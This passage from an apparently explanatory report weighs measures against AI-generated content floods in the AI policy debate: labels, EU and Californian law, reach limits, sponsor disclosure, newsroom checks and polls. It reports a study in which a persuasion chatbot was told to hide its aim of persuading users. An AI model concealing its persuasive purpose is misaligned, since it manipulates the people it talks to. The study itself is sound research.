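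| What Wang and colleagues measured | Scale | Change with the AI label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How accurate the article seemed | 5 points | −0.163 |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | 4 points | −0.096 |
| Support for the policy | 5 points | No detectable change |
| Concern about misinformation online | 5 points | No detectable change |

Neither experiment measured salience. The closest measure was interest in learning more, which fell by about 3% of the scale's range. If a label weakened a flood's effect on priorities by the same proportion, the operator could offset the loss with about 3% more views. The label also came at the end of the article, and reading about an issue may be enough to make it seem important, even to readers who doubt the source.

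Labels could work better in a real feed, which mixes human and AI writing. In an experiment with Airbnb profiles that *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes, people trusted supposedly AI-written profiles less only when they thought they were seeing such a mixture. Labels might also reduce reach, because posts that get fewer reactions rank lower and labels reduced engagement on TikTok. However, *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that in other research, a label saying only that AI had made a post barely changed whether people intended to engage with it. Warnings that a post might mislead did more to discourage sharing, but a platform could not honestly put them on accurate posts about electricity prices.

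### What European and Californian law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that entered the market on or after that date. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave older systems until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*.

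The amendment did not delay the Act's other disclosure duties. Since August 2, publishers have had to label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies don't have to mark content that was already in circulation (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (FEDIL, *AI Act update*).

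The Commission's voluntary code tells companies how to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) says signatories must combine signed metadata with invisible watermarks, so a file that loses one may still carry the other.

Much of a flood could fall outside these rules. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic, so a cartoon blaming a data centre for high bills would not count. The labelling duty for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A site such as Acutus, which published articles seconds after the last correction, might claim that exemption. People who post for purely personal reasons are also exempt, and Rijsbosch and colleagues think this could cover many social media users.

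The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to society. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one optional way to do so.

From August 2, 2026, California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires makers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden provenance data in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting it. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and must not knowingly strip it out, which addresses the removal that Rijsbosch and colleagues observed. The act does not cover text, which is the easiest medium to produce in bulk.

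California also requires political committees to put a disclaimer on advertisements that AI generated or substantially altered. The rule covers election advertising, but much of the AI debate takes place in ordinary posts and articles about policy.

### Limiting distribution

Platforms can slow a flood by limiting how often new accounts can post. In the earlier cost estimate, a thousand accounts posting ten times a day published 100,000 posts in ten days for $1,300, at $1 an account. If the platform allowed new accounts only two posts a day, the operator would need 5,000 accounts to finish on time, and the cost would rise to $5,300. This would raise the cost more than a tenfold increase in the price of AI text would, though neither would stop a government.

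Limiting how many people see a new account's posts would do more. In the example of the four AI risks, nine of the flood's 9,000 posts got 100,000 views each, which gave electricity use 62% of all views. If the platform held every post from a new account to 5,000 views until a person had checked the account, electricity use would get about 34% of views, not much above its original 25%. The platform would have to check only nine accounts, because the other posts would never reach the limit.

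Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the experiment on X suggest that such limits could affect what people see and prioritise, but neither involved a flood.

Limits on new accounts also affect genuine newcomers. A page that residents start the week they learn of a planned data centre looks much like a new fake account, and a delay of even a few days could make them miss a council vote. Operators of fake accounts can get around the limits by buying older accounts or getting established users to share their posts. Most exposure to the Russian accounts in 2016 came through retweets by ordinary users, so a limit would have to count views of reposts too.

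Removing networks of coordinated accounts avoids some of this harm, because investigators consider shared links and timing as well as an account's age. The best-documented removals in the AI debate involved accounts that almost nobody had seen, so they provide little evidence of what removing a popular network would achieve. Weedon and colleagues argue that platforms should judge who is behind AI-generated content and what they are doing with it, because the same video could come from a teenager experimenting or a fraud network.

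*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes controls that let users adjust the amount of AI-generated content in their feeds. TikTok was considering such a control in early 2026, though without an option to block AI content completely. The people who chose to see less would probably be those who already distrust AI content, while others would see as much as before. The control would also depend on the platform recognising AI-made posts.

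### Money and disclosure

Many floods exist only to make money. In mid-2025, YouTube stopped sharing advertising revenue with channels that clearly mass-produced AI videos, according to Weedon and colleagues. This gives spammers less reason to publish, but a campaign with political aims doesn't need the revenue.

Telling people who is behind paid advocacy and what the sponsor wants may work better than telling them that AI wrote it. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). One group saw no notice, another saw the EU's label for AI-generated content, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim of persuading them.

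| What people saw | Rise in support for the policy, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label failed even though nearly everyone remembered it, probably because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the instructions roughly halved the effect.

The disclosure's effect on salience is less clear. People who saw the instructions thought of more arguments against the chatbot. In the Yale television experiments, viewers who silently argued against the stories changed their priorities less, which suggests that disclosure might protect priorities as well as opinions. But the people who saw the chatbot's instructions also wrote slightly more messages and spent longer in the conversation, so they may have thought more about the subject while agreeing less with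 the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a conversation, and people give far less attention to a post in a feed.

EU rules already require political advertisers to identify their advertisements and name the sponsor. Under a similar rule for influencers, followers could have learned who was paying for posts about AI chips. The recruiter in Wisconsin asked for secrecy as well as favourable posts, which suggests that the client wanted the payment hidden. If so, a disclosure rule could deter some clients from starting such campaigns.

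Sponsors can evade such a rule by paying through new companies with uninformative names, as American super PACs allegedly did. Covert foreign operators would ignore it. Voluntary promises are easier to agree on but harder to enforce. In March 2026, Quebec's legislature unanimously called on its parties to follow a code that includes labeling AI-generated campaign content and promising not to use deepfakes. Parties that break the code face no penalty except bad publicity.

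### Source checks in newsrooms

An editor's check can stop a story before it gains the trust of an outlet's readers. The experiment with 48 American outlets showed that even a few articles can get many people talking, so checking stories before publication is a low-cost way to limit a flood's effect.

The Iranian operation published almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. If checking a contributor took half an hour per article, the checks would have taken about 50 hours in total, or about four hours per outlet over 15 months. One invented reporter, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer, but public information on Instagram placed his account in Iran. A phone or video call would probably have exposed the others too, though calls will stop working as a check once AI-made faces and voices are good enough to pass them.

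Identity checks would not have caught a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time. The operation ran a Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center, whose local staff wrote most of its original material and seem not to have known that they worked for a Russian group. An editor who called them would have spoken to real people with real views, and would have had to ask who paid them. Strict checks also make life harder for freelancers who need pseudonyms, such as reporters in countries that jail journalists.

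Even genuine sources can flood a newsroom. The editors in the 1982 experiment followed the mix of subjects in the stories a trusted wire service sent them, without realising it. A newsroom could guard against this by counting its own stories about each AI risk every month and checking whether the mix reflects its own judgment or the material it was sent. Nobody has tested whether this would change what editors publish.

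Newsrooms could also reduce a flood's influence on chatbots by reporting on topics with little reliable coverage, where chatbots repeat propaganda most often. For example, a local paper that explains whether a planned data centre will raise bills gives chatbots a reliable source to cite.

### Helping officials hear the public

Officials could stop treating the number of messages they receive as a measure of public concern. An agency can ask each sender to confirm a comment with a code sent to a phone or postal address. This would have stopped most of the fake comments on net neutrality, which were submitted in the names of people who knew nothing about them. It would not stop a company with thousands of phone numbers, and it would exclude some people who have good reason to withhold their details, such as an employee criticising an employer's data centre. The agency could still read unconfirmed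 comments for their arguments but leave them out of any count.

Checking comments afterwards works less well, because few people may reply, as the Los Angeles air regulator found.

A random-sample poll avoids the problem because the pollster chooses whom to ask. A simple random sample of about 400 adults measures opinion to within five percentage points in a town of 20,000 or a city of two million, however many emails the council has received. Real polls are less precise because of weighting. A small council cannot afford a poll for every decision. The sample must come from phone numbers or addresses to keep out fake respondents.

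In a citizens' panel, a few dozen people chosen at random spend several days hearing evidence and discussing it. The panel can show officials which AI risks residents would prioritise after learning about them, which may differ from the public's current concerns. However, the organisers choose the experts and the questions, so they can also set the agenda.

Polls and panels protect officials from counting invented people as members of the public. But if a flood has changed the public's priorities, a good poll will accurately show the change rather than correct for it.

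### Objections

A flood of true articles is legal speech, and a law that limited volume would affect a union's campaign against AI layoffs as much as an anonymous operator's. Even a disclaimer has a drawback. Adam Silver, who chairs California's campaign-finance regulator, said a disclaimer becomes "an intermediary between the recipient and the speaker" (Greenwood (2026), in *Q&A*). He was referring to research by an association of political consultants, which found that a disclaimer at the end of an advertisement reduced trust in the advertisement even when the content was the same.

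That loss of trust affects real campaigners who use AI. A residents' group with no money might use an AI-made picture on a leaflet and have to label it, while a company could hire an illustrator and avoid the label. This disadvantage may shrink as people become used to AI. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the label reduced an article's perceived accuracy less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI.

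Leaving the problem to platforms avoids government censorship but gives more power over the public agenda to a few companies, some of which have a stake in the AI debate. X's owner, for example, also runs an AI company that needs data centres, so a decision by X to limit suspicious posts against data centres would be hard to trust. Applying the same rules to all subjects would help, as would letting outside researchers see which accounts a platform had limited.

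Warnings about floods can themselves set the agenda, as X's announcement about Chinese accounts may have done for data centres. They can also reduce trust in unrelated information, as misinformation labels did in research that Wang and colleagues cite, though their own AI label did not make people more worried about misinformation.

Companies could remove small campaigns quietly, announce only those that have spread beyond one platform, and list the rest in a regular report. However, journalists and other platforms would then find out about the small campaigns later, and OpenAI's reports have helped others to investigate even when the operations had reached almost nobody.

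### Which measures have the best evidence?

This ranking is based on the strength of the evidence that each measure would protect people's priorities or officials' understanding of them, not on how much the measure would achieve if it worked perfectly.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Random-sample polls for officials | Fake messages cannot change whom a pollster selects | Does nothing for the public's own priorities |
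| 2 | Limits on reach and changes to ranking | Changing feeds on X changed some users' priorities | No test against a flood |
| 3 | Source checks in newsrooms | A few news articles got thousands of people posting | No test of the checks themselves |
| 4 | Disclosure of sponsors and their aims | Halved a chatbot's persuasive effect | No measure of salience, easy to evade |
| 5 | Identity checks on comments | Campaigns have often used real people's names without permission | Excludes some genuine commenters |
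| 6 | AI labels and provenance data | Slightly reduced interest in a policy | Many AI-made posts get no label |
| 7 | Bans by AI companies | Have interrupted known campaigns | Operators can change models |

Polls come first because they are protected by how pollsters choose respondents, which does not require spotting AI-written text. Limits on reach have the best evidence for protecting the public itself, but platforms probably need to impose them before a flood's accounts gain followers, since users in the experiment on X kept following accounts they had found through the algorithmic feed.
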